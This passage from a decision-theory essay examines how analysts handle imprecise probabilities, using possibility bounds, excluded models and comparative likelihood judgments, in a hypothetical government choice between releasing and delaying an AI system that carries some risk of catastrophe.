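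Carr could reply that reliability is just credence about which prior is correct. That is plausible if reliability comes as precise weights that can be averaged, but less so if the government can only rank the ranges by how much it trusts them, since a ranking doesn't provide weights. The commenter who disagreed with Vinding raises a different problem, that Gärdenfors, Sahlin and Hill seem to assume this extra structure without justifying it. For AI, someone would have to explain why a prior is reliable enough for a catastrophe with a loss of 30 units but not for one with a loss of 50.

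### Bounds that mark only what is possible

The philosopher Gregor Betz argues that climate scientists who can't justify probabilities should report what is possible. If an analyst does this for AI, she doesn't intend her bound as a judgment of likelihood. But would such a bound exclude any catastrophic outcomes?

It depends on what she counts as possible. She could include every future that nobody has shown to conflict with existing knowledge. Nobody has shown this for an AI catastrophe, so she would have to include one and allow it any probability up to 100%. If delay could also end in a catastrophe, she would have to include that too. The worst result is then a loss of 50 for release and 51 for delay, so maxmin selects release because of a 1-unit difference, regardless of any evidence about which catastrophe is more likely.

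Alternatively, she could include a future only after someone has shown that it is consistent with existing knowledge. This list could be much shorter, and it might omit a catastrophe because nobody has worked out in detail how it would happen. The omission would not mean that she thought it unlikely. But if a government then released the system because no catastrophe was on the list, it would be treating an unproven danger as negligible. The analyst can avoid judging likelihood only if she does not recommend that anyone ignore the futures she has left out.

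### Too unlikely to include

An analyst who excludes a model because it is too unlikely has made a judgment of probability, even if she doesn't assign it a number. The climate scientists who called the emissions of SSP5-8.5 implausible, for example, didn't give a numerical probability. Good's check on a worst case requires a similar judgment about whether a prior is believable.

An appendix to *Should you go with your best guess?*, written mostly by Clifton, explains how a person can make such judgments before assigning numbers. It starts with comparisons such as "rain is more likely than snow". If she can compare every pair of events, and her comparisons are transitive and meet a few other conditions, exactly one probability distribution fits them. If she leaves some pairs unranked but is otherwise coherent, a set of distributions fits instead.

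Suppose the analyst considers a model, M, that gives a 60% chance of catastrophe. She judges that M is less likely to be correct than a fair coin is to land heads five times in a row (about 3.1%), but she has no view about where M's probability falls between 0% and 3.1%. She leaves M out as too unlikely, and the models she keeps all give a 1% chance of catastrophe. Under maxmin, release costs 0.5 and the government goes ahead.

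However, her own judgments allow M to have a probability of almost 3.1%. The overall chance of catastrophe would then be 0.031 × 60% + 0.969 × 1%, or about 2.8%, which is high enough to justify delay. She sincerely called M unlikely, but she never claimed that the chance of catastrophe is only 1%. The edge of her set shows which models she kept, but how likely she thinks a catastrophe is also depends on the probability she gives the excluded models.

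To defend the recommendation to release, she needs a more demanding comparison. M raises the overall chance of catastrophe above 2% if its own probability is more than about 1.7%. If she thinks M is less likely than six heads in a row (about 1.6%), she can leave it out without affecting the decision. She still doesn't have to give M an exact probability. But if she leaves out ten models like M, their combined probability has to stay below about 1.7%, so judging each one unlikely on its own isn't enough.
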